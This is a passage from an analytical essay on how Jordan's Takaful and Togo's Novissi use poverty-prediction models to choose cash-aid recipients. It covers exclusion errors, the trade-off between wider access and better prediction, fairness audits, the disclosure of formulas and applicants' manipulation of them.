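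Janz and Nimeh also count eleven filters that the Fund uses to limit inclusion errors by automatically excluding families. In 2022 the Fund added one that excludes families whose estimated or reported income exceeds 100 dinars per person for the first five members and 50 for each further member. This limit is stricter than the official cut-off for every family size.

In 2022, the formula still used weights from a household survey conducted in 2017 and 2018, when the official poverty rate among Jordanians was 15.7%. By early 2022, the rate was 24.1%. The formula could still identify families with few assets, but it did not account for how the pandemic and the price rises that followed had changed what those assets indicated about a family's poverty.

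### What Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023. Thirty-six were with people who had applied for Takaful, and nine were with people who had applied for aid without specifying the programme. The others included shop workers who help people apply, charity staff and officials. The organisation also read 395 posts and comments in two Facebook groups, which it notes are not statistically representative. This method can show how the system fails particular families, but not how often it does so.

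One problem was the application form. Several people told Human Rights Watch that they could submit it only if their declared expenses were no higher than their income. The Fund replied that expenses could exceed income by about 20%, and that it had introduced the limit because many applicants declared high expenses and no income. But poor families often spend more than they earn, by borrowing or getting help from relatives. Ten applicants admitted changing their figures to get the form accepted. One man who had lost his job entered a false income of 300 dinars.

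The harm a false figure does depends on family size. That man had a wife and four children, so his 300 dinars came to 50 per person, far below the 2022 cut-off. Someone living alone would lose their place by declaring 120 dinars, less than half the minimum wage.

Family size matters even more for Jordanian women with foreign husbands. Jordanian law doesn't let these women pass on their citizenship, and the Fund counts only citizens as members of the household. A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Fatima had an Egyptian husband, four children and a family income of 300 dinars, or 50 dinars per person. The Fund's rules count only her, which makes her income 300 dinars per person, two and a half times the cut-off. The Fund paid her in the first emergency round, when families like hers were eligible, then rejected her three times. Better prediction would not have helped her, because the error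 is in a rule that officials wrote.

Other complaints concern indicators that are sensible on average but wrong for particular families. The formula treats high electricity use as a sign of wealth, but Human Rights Watch cites a study of Amman in which almost 75% of low- to middle-income households lived in badly insulated flats, which cost more to heat. In the southern village of al-Burbaita, residents use old cars to fetch water. A local activist had registered six or seven of his neighbours' cars in his own name to improve their owners' chances of getting aid.

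The Fund answered that an older car lowers a family's chances but doesn't exclude it, and that about a quarter of Takaful recipients own one. Data from Janz and Nimeh are consistent with this. Among households that first applied in early 2022, 18% of those the programme accepted had a car, compared with 35% of those it refused. The formula partly causes this gap, so the gap doesn't establish whether car owners are better off.

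The World Bank defended the programme as one of the most redistributive and cost-effective in Jordan. In a fact sheet, the Bank estimates that it reduced poverty by 1.4 percentage points in 2021, more than any other item in the state budget, and says the government has revised the formula several times. Both sides could be right, because a programme can cut poverty substantially and still refuse many families who need it. An exclusion error rate would help show how serious the refusals are. Human Rights Watch urged the government to publish one, along with the full list of indicators and weights, which the Fund had declined to release.

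Much of the exclusion came from a shortage of places rather than from the formula. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 households applied for 120,000 places, so at least 280,000 had to be refused under any ranking. Hiba Zayadin, a researcher at Human Rights Watch, made a similar point in a talk, arguing that a technically perfect algorithm would still do harm if the policy behind it was flawed (summarised in *Poor Enough for the Algorithm?*, a post from CHRGJ, a human rights centre at New York University). Greater accuracy could not have reduced the number of refusals, but it still matters because it determines who is refused, and a family with no income has more to lose from a bad ranking than one just below the poverty line.

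Since then, Jordan has paid more families but kept the ranking. Monthly support reached 248,912 households, up from about 220,000 in 2023, according to Zawya's *Jordan*, a news report on the Fund's accounts for 2025. Refugees remain outside the programme because UN agencies and charities run separate aid for them, according to the National Aid Fund's *Stakeholder Engagement Plan* (2025). Janz and Nimeh add that, until the summer of 2024, the Fund did not remove families whose circumstances had improved, so their places did not open up for others.

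Jordan's government and its funders still favour targeting. The World Bank's *Jordan's National Aid Fund Cash Transfer Program* (2024) calls the programme best practice, and UNICEF's *Social Protection* describes a new national strategy for 2025 to 2033 as part of a continuing move towards targeted support. The Bank is also lending to a follow-on programme. Ammon News' *World Bank disburses $111mln to Jordan's Social Protection Program* reports that this programme has $400 million in funding and that the government expected to launch a new social registry by June 2026.

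### When more payments find more of the poor

If better models are hard to build, a programme can find more poor people by moving the cut-off. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare the two options with the prediction-access ratio:

prediction-access ratio = gain in recall from wider access / gain in recall from better prediction

The programme can widen access by raising *α*, the share of people it can reach, or improve prediction by raising *ρ*², the share of the variation in welfare that the model explains. A ratio above 1 means that the programme would find more of the poor through a small increase in *α* than through an equal increase in *ρ*².

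The recall formula gives the ratio for rural Togo. The table shows the effect of raising each quantity by ten percentage points:

| Rural Togo | Share paid | Variation explained | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it was | 29% | 14% | 46% |
| Better model | 29% | 24% | 51% |
| More payments | 39% | 14% | 57% |

The extra payments add about eleven points of recall and the better model about six, so the ratio is roughly 2.

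Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that, for small changes, the ratio is at least 1 when three conditions hold: the model explains between 15% and 85% of the variation, the poor make up between 3% and 50% of the population, and there are no more places than poor people. When places are very scarce, the ratio becomes very large. Improving the model is the better choice when the model is almost worthless, because a little information then helps a great deal. It is also the better choice when the model is almost perfect and there are exactly enough places, because a better model then removes the last few errors.

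A study of German records covering 553,980 spells of unemployment used a model to predict how long each person would stay out of work. The model explained 15% of the variation in these durations. About 15% of the spells lasted more than a year, and to find three-quarters of them, the employment service would have to examine about 40% of all jobseekers. For most realistic capacities, examining more people helped more than improving the model did.

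They also tried a simple decision tree with at most four questions about each person. It identified 1 to 8% fewer of the long-term unemployed than the complex model, a gap the service could close by examining somewhat more people. The tree fits on one sheet of paper, and a caseworker can explain it. For a government that has to justify its refusals, a slightly larger programme with a simple rule may therefore be better than a smaller one with a complex model.

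### The price of another payment

The ratio leaves out cost. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues account for it with a rule that favours widening access when the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of an equal-sized improvement in prediction, is less than the ratio. Their case for access is easiest to accept where access is cheap, as in the German example, where reaching one more person requires an interview with a caseworker rather than the full payment a cash programme would require.

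The $4 million for Novissi's rural phase, split equally among 29% of 154,238 registrants, comes to about $89 each. Suppose a programme of this size had the accuracy of Togo's national simulation. To raise recall from 50% to 63%, it could either replace the phone model with a proxy means test or keep the phone model and, by the recall formula, pay about 41% of registrants instead of 29%. The second option would mean some 18,500 more payments, costing about $1.7 million, or $11 for every registrant.

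At the median published price of $4.00 per household, a proxy means test would cost about $620,000 if every registrant came from a separate household. At that price, improving prediction is much cheaper than making more payments to find the same number of poor people. More payments become the cheaper option if a household visit costs more than $11. The survey can therefore be cheaper even when the ratio is 2 in favour of access.

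This comparison assumes the additional payments are worth nothing unless they reach the poorest 29%. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues make a related simplification. They assume that selecting someone who is not among the worst-off does no harm, so they measure only the share of the worst-off whom the system finds.

That assumption is reasonable for the recipients in rural Togo, where most of those just above the cut-off were also poor by the international line and would have benefited from the money. Nobody loses if a donor pays for the wider programme with new funds. But if the budget stays at $4 million and the programme pays 41% of registrants, the payment falls from about $89 to $63. More of the poorest people then get something, while those already being paid lose almost a third of their aid. Recall rises in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the programme has more money or is making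 smaller payments.

### Universal payments and a fixed budget

A universal payment reaches everyone, so recall is 100% and no one needs a poverty score. Aiken and colleagues ran a simulation of this for Togo, in which dividing the same $4 million among all 154,238 people gave each person $26.

They compared the universal payment with each targeting method at every possible number of recipients, always dividing the whole budget equally among those selected. They added up the benefits with the same kind of well-being formula as the later Bangladesh study. Every targeting method beat the universal payment, provided that the programme chose a suitable number of recipients. The phone model did best in the rural programme, but in the national one it did no better than choosing by area or by household assets.

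The result is strong evidence against spreading a small emergency budget over everyone. But the researchers used survey data on how poor everyone was to find the best number of recipients, and a government won't have that data for its own applicants. A programme that pays too few people could do worse than a universal one. The calculation also omits the cost of screening and any resentment the selection causes. In Jordan, 14 of the people Human Rights Watch interviewed distrusted Takaful's choices, and nine of them suspected favouritism or corruption.

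Human Rights Watch wants the government to find more money to pay benefits to all children, all old people and all people with disabilities, whatever their income, rather than spread the existing budget thinly across everyone. These categories are much easier to check than poverty. A birth certificate proves a child's age, and applicants can produce one if an official wrongly refuses them. Human Rights Watch cites an estimate by the consultancy Development Pathways that a modest package would cost Jordan 280 million dinars ($395 million), or less than 1% of GDP, in the first year, and slightly more than 2% of GDP by 2035.

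The plan's first-year price of 280 million dinars is close to what Jordan already spends. Zawya reports monthly transfers of 21.2 million dinars in 2025, or about 254 million a year. Affordability is therefore a weak objection to the first year, though not to later ones. A stronger objection is that the poorest families could lose out if the new benefits replaced the old ones. In 2025, the Fund's transfers came to about 18 dinars a month for each of the 1.16 million people they covered. Zawya gives this group as 13.48% of the population, which implies a total of 8.6 million. Split among all of them, 280 million dinars a year is less than 3 dinars a month each. Poor families would get more than this average because they tend to have more children, but probably not the six times as much they would need to match their current transfers.

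The case for universal benefits in Jordan therefore depends on new money. Human Rights Watch argues that the money exists, citing the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. The ILO says governments can raise revenue or move funds from elsewhere, and that the spending can more than pay for itself through economic growth. The World Bank also endorses universal protection as a long-term goal, but says targeting is among the most cost-effective options for governments with little to spend. The Togo simulation supports the Bank's position when the budget is fixed, as it was for Novissi, but it doesn't cover cases where a government could choose to spend more.

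Emergencies make the choice harder because the weeks after a flood are too short to set up a scheme that pays every child or pensioner. A state that already runs one has a list of people and a way to reach them, so it can increase the payments. Other states have to ration whatever money they have.

### The poorest and those whom cash helps most

Both the recall formula and the case for targeting treat the poorest people as the right recipients. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues count how many of the worst-off a system finds, but they don't measure what the help does for them. The Togo simulation estimates benefits, but it assumes that a dollar does more good for a poorer person. Neither measures who gains most from a payment.

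In an emergency, the poorest people may not be the hardest hit. A subsistence farmer may be very poor and lose little in a lockdown, while a market trader with higher average consumption loses all their income. Novissi's first phase gave priority to people like the trader, and its rural phase to people like the farmer. The first phase's rule was bad at finding the poorest, but no one has measured how well it found people whose work had stopped.

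Evidence from Jordan suggests that the effects of cash also depend on more than poverty. Janz and Nimeh compared families just below the cut-off with families just above it over two years. Recipient families were 37 percentage points more likely to have all their children enrolled in school, an effect that came mainly from larger households. The heads of recipient families were 27 points more likely to be working, but the transfer had no significant effect on regular income or business ownership in rural areas. Excluding the transfer, recipient families had lower incomes than families just above the cut-off.

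These estimates are shaky. The researchers had to drop many households near the cut-off because of data errors, and they warn that school records may be less up to date for families outside the programme. When they compared recipients more broadly with similar families, the effect on enrolment was about half as large. The main comparison covers only recipients near the cut-off, who are the best-off, so it can't show whether the very poorest gain more or less. It still suggests that a programme meant to keep children in school would rank families differently from one meant to reach the lowest incomes.

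For emergencies, Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model to find the people whose consumption has fallen most, using changes in how they use their phones after a crisis. The model would have to be trained on measurements of the same people's consumption before and after the shock. Few poor countries collect this data, and the second survey would have to take place during the emergency. They also raise a simpler option, using phone location data to find people who were probably living in the affected area. After a flood, this could reach many of those who lost their homes without estimating anyone's poverty, but it would also select neighbours who lost nothing.

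## People missed before the model scores them, and groups missed more often

The 53% exclusion error of Togo's phone model covers only poor people whose phone records the researchers could score. Many others never reached the scoring stage of rural Novissi. Some lived in a canton outside the programme, some had no phone, and some never heard of the payments or gave up on the registration menu. Rural women were especially likely to miss out, because most of them did not own a phone.

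### Six steps to a payment

For Novissi to pay a poor person in an eligible canton, six things had to go right. Aiken and colleagues estimated the share of people who got through each step:

| Step | Share who got through |
|---|---|
| Held a voter card | 83–98% |
| Had a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Had used the SIM recently | 72–97% |
| Knew of the programme and tried to register | 35–46% |
| Completed the registration | 72% |
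| Selected by the model, if poor | 47% |

Several of the ranges are wide because the records are patchy. The electoral roll had 3.6 million names, but estimates of the adult population ran from 3.7 to 4.4 million. For phones, the low figure is the share of rural adults who owned one in 2018 and 2019, and the high figure is the share of all Togolese households with at least one.

To get a score, a person had to have made a call or sent a text between March and September 2020. Only about 2.5% of phone numbers are new in a typical month, so few applicants should have failed this step. Yet 27% of the SIM cards that people used to register had no record of a call or text in that period. Aiken and colleagues suspect that people bought new SIMs to register, or used spare ones in phones that hold several.

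Among people who had a phone, more were missed because they never tried to register than for any other reason. The government advertised the programme by radio, text message and field teams, and 245,454 subscribers tried to sign up, in areas with 528,562 voters. That is 46% of the number of voters, or 40% after correcting for attempts from elsewhere. A separate estimate for people with low phone-based scores gives 35%. The registration menu asked five questions, but people needed an average of four attempts to complete it, and more than a quarter of those who tried never did.

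### Why the losses overlap

Multiplying the six shares suggests that the programme selected between 4% and 13% of the poor. This overstates the loss because many people fail at more than one step. Suppose that in a village of 100 people, 20 have no voter card and 50 have no phone. Multiplying the shares who have each gives 40 people with both, but if everyone without a card also lacks a phone, the actual number is 50.

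Aiken and colleagues measured the overlap by following the people in their rural phone survey through the later steps. The table shows the share remaining after each one:

| Step | All phone users | Poorest 29% |
|---|---|---|
| Held a voter card | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Tried to register | 45% | 60% |
| Completed the registration | 35% | 47% |
| Selected by the model | 16% | 29% |

Multiplying the separate estimates for the same four steps gives only 10 to 15% of the poor, instead of 29%. One reason is that nearly everyone with a phone also had a voter card. Another is that poor people were more likely to apply than phone users in general.

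Even so, just over half of the poor phone users dropped out before selection, and the model rejected another 19%. A better model could have helped only those who were rejected.

The estimate that 29% of poor phone users were reached is also too high for the programme as funded. The calculation selects 47% of the people who registered, but Novissi had money for only 29% of them. About half of those selected were poor. If that proportion held at the actual budget, the programme would have reached about 18% of poor phone users. Selecting more people than the budget allowed may also explain part of the model's higher recall among registrants, which was 61% instead of 47%.

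These figures exclude people without a phone, because the interviewers worked by phone. If half of the poor in these cantons used phones, in line with rural phone ownership in 2018 and 2019, the programme would have reached 29% of poor phone users but only about 14% of all the poor. It would have missed the other 86%, compared with the model's exclusion error of 53%.

This figure is rough. Phone ownership had probably grown by late 2020, and some people without a phone could register on someone else's, but the poor are less likely than average to own one. Still, the gap is too large to treat an error rate measured among phone users as the programme's error rate. The gap also matters for accountability, because people who never managed to apply have no refusal to appeal.

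### How a poverty map misses places

The government had chosen the 100 cantons before any of these steps. A family in the canton ranked 101st got nothing from the rural phase, however poor it was. The programme also used voter cards to determine which canton a person lived in. About one in ten survey respondents lived in a different prefecture from where they had registered to vote, so a poor family that had moved to an eligible canton could miss out because their cards still listed the old one.

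The satellite map had a correlation of 0.57 with surveyed consumption, which, under the recall formula, suggests that the map included about 52 of the 100 poorest cantons. The true number may be higher, because noise from the survey's small canton samples lowers the correlation. When Aiken and colleagues averaged the phone-based scores by canton, the averages had a correlation of 0.84 with the map but only 0.57 with the survey, the same as the map's. Either the survey is the least accurate of the three measures, or the map and the phone scores share some errors.

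A satellite model learns how visible features such as roads, buildings, vegetation and night-time lights relate to wealth in surveyed places, then applies those patterns elsewhere. Its estimates can be wrong where the same features correspond to a different level of wealth, or where a poor settlement looks much like its richer neighbours.

*Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps Using Mobile Phone and Satellite* (Algama, Chandana and colleagues, 2026) tested how such errors would affect a programme in Sri Lanka that could serve only a fixed number of places. The study combined satellite data with phone records from 2013 to rank the country's 13,985 smallest administrative divisions. The reference measure was an index of housing, utilities and household assets from the 2012 census. Trained on some districts and tested on others, the model found 83% of the poorest quarter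 of divisions. Choosing the divisions that were darkest at night found 45%.

Results in individual regions differ widely from the average. The researchers also trained the model on eight of Sri Lanka's nine provinces and tested it on the ninth. It found 94% of the poorest quarter of divisions in the Western Province but only 46% in the Northern Province, where a lottery would have found 25%. This test is the closest to Togo's situation because Togo's map came from a model trained in neighbouring countries. *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022) notes that models trained on Togo's phone data are also more accurate in some regions than in others.

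The Sri Lankan model also ranked places less accurately in cities than in the countryside. Its correlation with the asset index was 0.52 among urban divisions and 0.76 among rural ones. All 1,925 divisions that the researchers labelled as poor for training were rural, so the model had no examples of urban poverty to learn from. An index based on housing and utilities can also rate a city district as well off even if its residents have little money for food.

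Poor pockets in richer areas were a smaller problem. Algama and colleagues measured how much each division differed from its eight nearest neighbours. The model's errors were 10.8% larger in the third of divisions that differed most than in the third that differed least, and the overall relationship between difference and error was weak. The measure also counts rich pockets in poor areas, so it doesn't show how many poor places the map missed. The researchers tried giving the model the differences between each division's satellite data and its neighbours', but this raised recall by less than a fifth of a percentage point.

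A map can also look more detailed than it is. Tan and colleagues argue that any map's real resolution is the scale at which its predictions stay accurate, which may be much coarser than the images used to make it. In Sri Lanka, the model identified 86% of the 25 poorest districts but 55% of the 100 poorest small divisions. Identifying the divisions is harder partly because those 100 make up a much smaller share of the country.

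Even the 83% probably overstates success at finding people with little to live on. The asset index itself identified only 17 of the 25 districts with the most consumption poverty. Algama and colleagues also could not rule out that information about the test areas had leaked into the image data during training, which would inflate the scores.

### Two tests of fairness that can conflict

Programmes that miss the same share of the poor overall can differ greatly in how often they miss each group. One fairness test is whether the exclusion error rate is the same in every group, so that a poor woman is as likely to be paid as a poor man. Another is whether each group's share of the payments matches its share of the poor.

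A hypothetical programme shows how the tests can conflict. It has 500 payments for two groups of 1,000 people. Poverty is common in group A and rare in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Poor people | 400 | 100 |
| Payments under plan 1 | 400 | 100 |
| Poor people reached | 240 (60%) | 30 (30%) |
| Payments under plan 2 | 300 | 200 |
| Poor people reached | 200 (50%) | 50 (50%) |

Plan 1 divides the payments in proportion to the number of poor people in each group. The model misses 70% of the poor people in group B, compared with 40% in group A, because it is harder to identify the 100 poor people among group B's 1,000 members. Plan 2 moves 100 payments from group A to group B to make the exclusion error rates equal. Group B then gets twice as many payments as it has poor people, and group A gets fewer payments than it has poor people. The programme reaches 250 poor people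 under Plan 2, down from 270 under Plan 1.

A perfect model would pass both tests, but with an imperfect one the government often has to choose between them. Equal exclusion error rates fit the purpose of emergency aid better, because they give poor people the same chance of help whatever group they belong to. The proportional test is weaker because group B would pass it even if all 100 of its payments under plan 1 went to people who were not poor.

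### What Togo's fairness audit found

Aiken and colleagues used the national household survey to audit the phone model by sex, ethnicity, religion, age, disability, marital status and number of children. They applied the proportional test, comparing the share of each group that the model selected with the share that was truly among the poorest 29%. They also compared each household's position in the model's ranking with its position by actual consumption. If the model consistently ranked a group as richer than it was, more of that group's poor members would miss out on aid.

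The model did not consistently rank women as richer than they were. The differences between ethnic groups, religions and age groups were small. None of the methods in the study divided payments exactly in proportion to poverty, and choosing recipients by area produced the largest gaps. The share of each ethnic group among the poorest 29% of people ranged from 23% for the Kotokoli to 43% for the Moba. Where ethnic groups live in different regions, a rule that pays whole regions can easily give one group too much and another too little. The phone model had no data on ethnicity, but it relied heavily on where people made their calls, so leaving ethnicity out did not guarantee fairness.

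These results are reassuring about the ranking, but neither measure gives each group's exclusion error rate. Ranking errors can cancel out. If the model rates half of a group's poor members as richer than they are and the other half as poorer by the same amount, the average error is zero, but many people in the first half still go unpaid.

The comparison by sex is also limited. The survey recorded these characteristics for the head of the household, and only 23% of the heads in the audit were women. The audit therefore covers few married women in households headed by men. The phone number could belong to anyone in the household, so the model may have scored a female head on a son's or brother's calls.

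The audit covers only households with usable phone records, which is its most serious limit. Households that gave no phone number were poorer, consuming an average of $1.75 a day compared with $2.56 for those that gave one. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did. Suppose the model is fair among phone owners, finding 47% of the poor men and 47% of the poor women. If poor people own phones at these average rates and nobody shares one, the model will find 33% of all poor men but only 16% of all poor women.

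The rural phone survey also suggests that women were missing mainly because of the phone requirement. Women made up only 23% of the phone users it represented, 23% of those who tried to register, 23% of those who succeeded, and 21% of those the model selected. Making the model fairer could have closed only that last, small gap. Novissi's first phase had paid women slightly more than men, about $22.50 a month compared with $20, but this did not help women who could not register.

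### Reaching people without phone records

Novissi did allow people to share phones. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) explains that each SIM card could register only one voter card, but a phone with several SIMs could register one person on each. A woman without a phone could therefore put her own SIM in a relative's phone. But a new SIM has no call history, so the model could not score it, and she would pass the second step but fail at the third.

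The programme could have covered these applicants with a simple second rule, setting aside some places for registrants without a score and giving farm workers among them priority. In the rural survey, paying farm workers first did only slightly worse than the phone model. Togo's voter roll already listed people's occupations, and Novissi's first phase had used them. The rule might work less well for registrants without a score, since the survey covered only people with phone records, but it would still give them a chance of payment.

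Registering people in person removes more of the barriers. In GiveDirectly's Bangladesh programme, interviewers visited every household, so nobody had to find out about the programme themselves or use a phone menu, but people without a phone were still ineligible. In-person registration therefore also needs a way to choose and pay people who don't have one. The same applies to other remote systems, such as South Africa's grant, which takes applications only online.

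Visiting everyone is expensive, but a programme can send staff where they are most needed. Togo could have compared registrations with voter numbers in each canton and sent teams where sign-up was proportionally lowest. Algama and colleagues similarly propose outreach in areas where phone coverage is weak or the map is known to fail, although they have not tested this. Extra registrations give the poorest a chance to compete for places and make refusals visible, but with a fixed budget they don't increase the number of people paid.

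The remaining option is to treat the lack of a phone as a sign of poverty. In Aiken and colleagues' Afghan study, this rule gave every place to randomly selected households without phones, and only about one in nine of those households was ultra-poor. In rural Togo, half of adults had no phone and the budget covered 29% of registrants, so the same rule could also have left nothing for poor people with phones.

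It would be better to reserve some places for households without phones. In the Afghan survey, 28% of ultra-poor households had no phone, so a programme there could set aside 28% of its payments for phoneless households and choose among them with a short survey or a village meeting. Only 16% of households would need this screening, so at $4.00 for each proxy means test it would cost about $0.64 per household in the whole population. The saving depends on whether village leaders or an existing list can identify the phoneless households without a visit to every home. Aiken and colleagues also warn that people may hide their phones once they know that not having one helps, so staff would have to check. This is easier in a village where neighbours know who has a phone.

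## What is disclosed, and to whom

The main argument for keeping selection formulas secret is that people who know how a programme selects recipients may hide a phone or a car to qualify. But people can't effectively challenge a decision they don't understand. How much a government should reveal depends on the information and who receives it. It can tell applicants that it uses a model, tell the public how the model works and how often it errs, tell refused applicants why they were refused, or give auditors the code and data.

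### Four kinds of disclosure

A programme should at least tell applicants that a computer score will decide their case. Someone who knows that the score comes from past phone use can register with the SIM card they normally use. A clear warning might have stopped some rural Novissi applicants from registering with SIM cards that the model could not score. Journalists and charities also learn that a model is in use and can ask about it, but they don't learn how well it works.

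Publishing the method and error rates lets outsiders judge the programme as a whole. Because Aiken and colleagues published theirs, outsiders can see that paying farm workers first would have worked about as well across Togo as the phone model. But a refused applicant can't tell from a 53% exclusion error rate whether the model was wrong about them. Publication can also come late and reach only specialists. People registered for rural Novissi in late 2020, and the study appeared as a working paper in 2021 and in a scientific journal in 2022. For *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy*, Kahn, Pere and colleagues (2024) interviewed 32 villagers in Togo about privacy, and none had attended high school.

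Telling people why they were refused helps them look for a mistake and decide whether to appeal. However, each person sees only their own case, so a poor woman can't tell from her refusal that the programme misses poor women more often than poor men.

Auditors who have the code and data can check that the software in use is the one the government described. They can also recount the errors, but for that they still need a separate survey of who is poor. If they work under a confidentiality agreement, they may be unable to tell applicants what they find.

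### Why a phone-based refusal is hard to explain

Kahn and colleagues report that Novissi sent people it refused a text message saying that they were not eligible at this time. A more informative message would have been hard to write, because every decision tree in the model added to or subtracted from a person's score. The researchers tested versions with up to 100 trees, each of which sorted people into as many as 20 groups by how they used their phones.

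Suppose the government had told a refused farmer which features raised his score most, such as where he made his calls, how much mobile data he used and how often he phoned at night. To check these figures, he would have needed his call records, the location of each phone tower and the researchers' definition of each feature. If his brother often borrowed the phone, the figures could be correct for the phone and still misrepresent the farmer's own use.

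The published list of the model's most important features would not have helped him either. Aiken and colleagues ranked features by how often the trees used them to divide people, so the list shows which features mattered across all subscribers, but not whether a feature raised or lowered one person's score.

A short survey score is much easier to explain. With Togo's twelve-item proxy means test, an official could give a family a sheet showing its recorded answers, the points for each, the total and the cut-off. A family listed as owning something it had sold could spot the mistake and work out whether correcting it would change the result. The sheet would help less if the family's answers were correct but it was poorer than the formula predicted. A bank record is even easier to explain, because the programme can name the account, the date and the deposit.

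Until 2021, Takaful had a similar problem with the size of its payments, which depended on a family's ranking. The National Aid Fund told Human Rights Watch that it dropped this method after people complained that it was arbitrary and confusing. It switched to payments that start at 40 dinars a month and rise with family size and circumstances such as disability or old age, so a family can check its payment for itself.

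### What Novissi and Takaful made public

The table compares what was public about Novissi by 2022 and about Takaful by June 2023, when Human Rights Watch published its report.

| | Novissi, rural phase | Takaful |
|---|---|---|
| Data used | Types of phone feature and the most important ones | Topics of the 57 indicators, with details of some |
| Formula | Training method, and weights of the twelve-item test used as the reference measure | Full list of indicators and their weights withheld |
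| Exclusion error rate | 53% among poor phone users | None published |
| Message to people refused | Not eligible at this time | "Not among the poorest" |
| Data for outside researchers | Surveys on request; phone and programme records restricted | Survey behind the formula not published |

Besides cars and electricity use, the Fund explained how some other indicators worked. A family's chances improved if it had a female head or a chronically ill member, or if it lived in a governorate with few jobs. The formula also counted a set income for each farm animal, based on Ministry of Agriculture figures.

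The Fund said it withheld the rest because the indicators and weights were for internal purposes only and were "constantly changing". The first reason restates the refusal. The second is a reason to date each published version, and if the weights really change that often, old ones are of little use to anyone trying to cheat. The second reason also seems inconsistent with Janz and Nimeh's finding that the 2022 formula still used weights from a 2017–2018 survey.

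The missing weights matter because the Fund's main defence depends on them. The Fund says that, apart from a few automatic exclusions such as owning a newer car, no single indicator can disqualify a family. But an old car or a fallow piece of land can still push a family's ranking past the cut-off, as Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch pointed out in an interview for *How Flawed Policies Lead to Flawed Technology* (Braunschweiger, 2023). Five people told Human Rights Watch they believed a car had counted against them, but without the weights they couldn't tell whether it had decided the outcome. Fatima, the woman whose Egyptian husband and children the Fund didn't count, suspected that she was refused because of her marriage. She appealed, and the Fund upheld its decision without explaining it.

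Technical detail doesn't always help readers understand a system. The Jordanian government described the formula as sorting poor households into 10 layers of 100 sub-layers each, "resulting in 1000 readings". Human Rights Watch showed the description to two researchers at the Distributed AI Research Institute. Alex Hanna could not tell whether officials had set the weights by hand or a computer had learned them, and Nyalleng Moorosi called the language "technical obfuscation". The description also cites a World Bank simulation as showing that the method approximates poverty well, but gives no error rate.

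### The argument for secrecy

Neither of the Fund's grounds is the usual argument for secrecy, which is that people who know a formula will cheat. That argument rests on three premises:

- People will learn the formula if the government publishes it, but not otherwise.
- People who learn it will change their behaviour or their answers to get a better score.
- These changes will be large and uneven enough to ruin the ranking.

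When the number of payments is fixed, applicants lowering their scores can change who gets paid only if some lower theirs more than others. If all of them lowered their scores by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the same people would be paid.

Evidence from Jordan and Colombia suggests that secrecy does not keep people from learning the formula. In al-Burbaita, villagers guessed that owning a car counted against them and put their cars in a neighbour's name, although the Fund had not released its weights. In Colombia, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget after local officials learned how the country's poverty score worked, according to a study by Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover cited in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020). Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of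 families hiding assets and borrowing children.

The Colombian case is strong evidence that manipulation can be expensive, but weaker evidence for keeping a formula from the public, because the manipulation followed disclosure to officials. Some officials have to know the rules to run a programme. If only they know them, they can help their friends, and outsiders will struggle to notice.

An experiment in Indonesia shows that people do change their answers, but they don't need to know the formula to do so. Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna, Benjamin Olken and Sudarno Sumarto studied what happened when a census included a question about flat-screen televisions. Björkegren and colleagues report that the question led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey, to seem less wealthy. Keeping the formula's weights secret would not have prevented this, because an interviewer has to ask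 the questions aloud. The paper's title, *The (lack of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, suggests that the damage was limited. A false answer about one item usually changes a score only slightly, and a visitor can check whether a household has a television.

### A test of disclosure in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether disclosure ruins a score. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya and used an app to record how they used their phones, but not what they said or wrote. In some weeks the researchers paid participants to change one behaviour, for example three shillings for each text sent, to measure how hard each behaviour was to change. Texts were easier to change than calls, and outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones.

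The researchers used these results to build a model that expects people to respond to it. For each behaviour, they assume:

behaviour under the rule = usual behaviour + weight / cost

The weight is the change in payment for one more call or text, and the cost measures how hard the behaviour is to change. A standard model uses the weights that best fit people's usual behaviour, while the resistant model uses those that fit best after people have adjusted. In the rule for predicting income, the standard model deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the resistant one only 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to manipulate. Outgoing calls are harder to manipulate, so the payment for each fell only from 0.625 to 0.542 cents.

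In the final stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to people it classed as high earners, intelligent or heavy phone users. Some participants knew only the goal, while others saw the formula, which used three behaviours, and had a calculator that showed how much each change in behaviour would earn them. The table gives the typical error in the weekly payment across the three goals.

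| | Standard model | Resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| Formula secret | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Formula disclosed | $4.93 | $4.31 |

Disclosure raised the standard model's error by 23%. The researchers estimate that transparency raises error by 8%, based on a comparison of the disclosed resistant model with the secret standard one. But the resistant model also had lower error than the standard one when both were secret, and disclosure raised the resistant model's error by 13%. These figures come from the April 2020 version of the study, which the researchers have since revised as *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026).

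The results show that a published formula can lose accuracy and that careful design can reduce the loss, but not how many more poor people an aid programme would miss. The models were weak from the start, with typical errors larger than the average payment of about $3, and the three-behaviour rules explained less than 2% of the variation in income. The income challenge also rewarded people for seeming rich, whereas an aid applicant wants to seem poor and might have to give up useful calls to do so. A three-part formula with a calculator is far easier to exploit than a model with a thousand features.

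The researchers estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate the app finds it 2.5 times as easy to do so as someone at the 10th, and that people with good technical skills find it slightly easier than others. If the same is true of aid applicants, publishing the formula would mainly hurt poor people who are less able to exploit it.

### When the payment comes only once

In a one-off emergency programme, people have much less time to change their behaviour. Novissi's model used phone records from March to September 2020, and registration opened in November. An applicant who learned the formula then could not change calls already made. The only way left to cheat was to register with somebody else's SIM card, but each card could register only one person, so its owner could not then register with it.

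The same protection applies to bank deposits and car registrations that predate a programme's announcement. People can change their interview answers on the spot, however, so a programme that relies on a survey needs some checks even if it pays only once.

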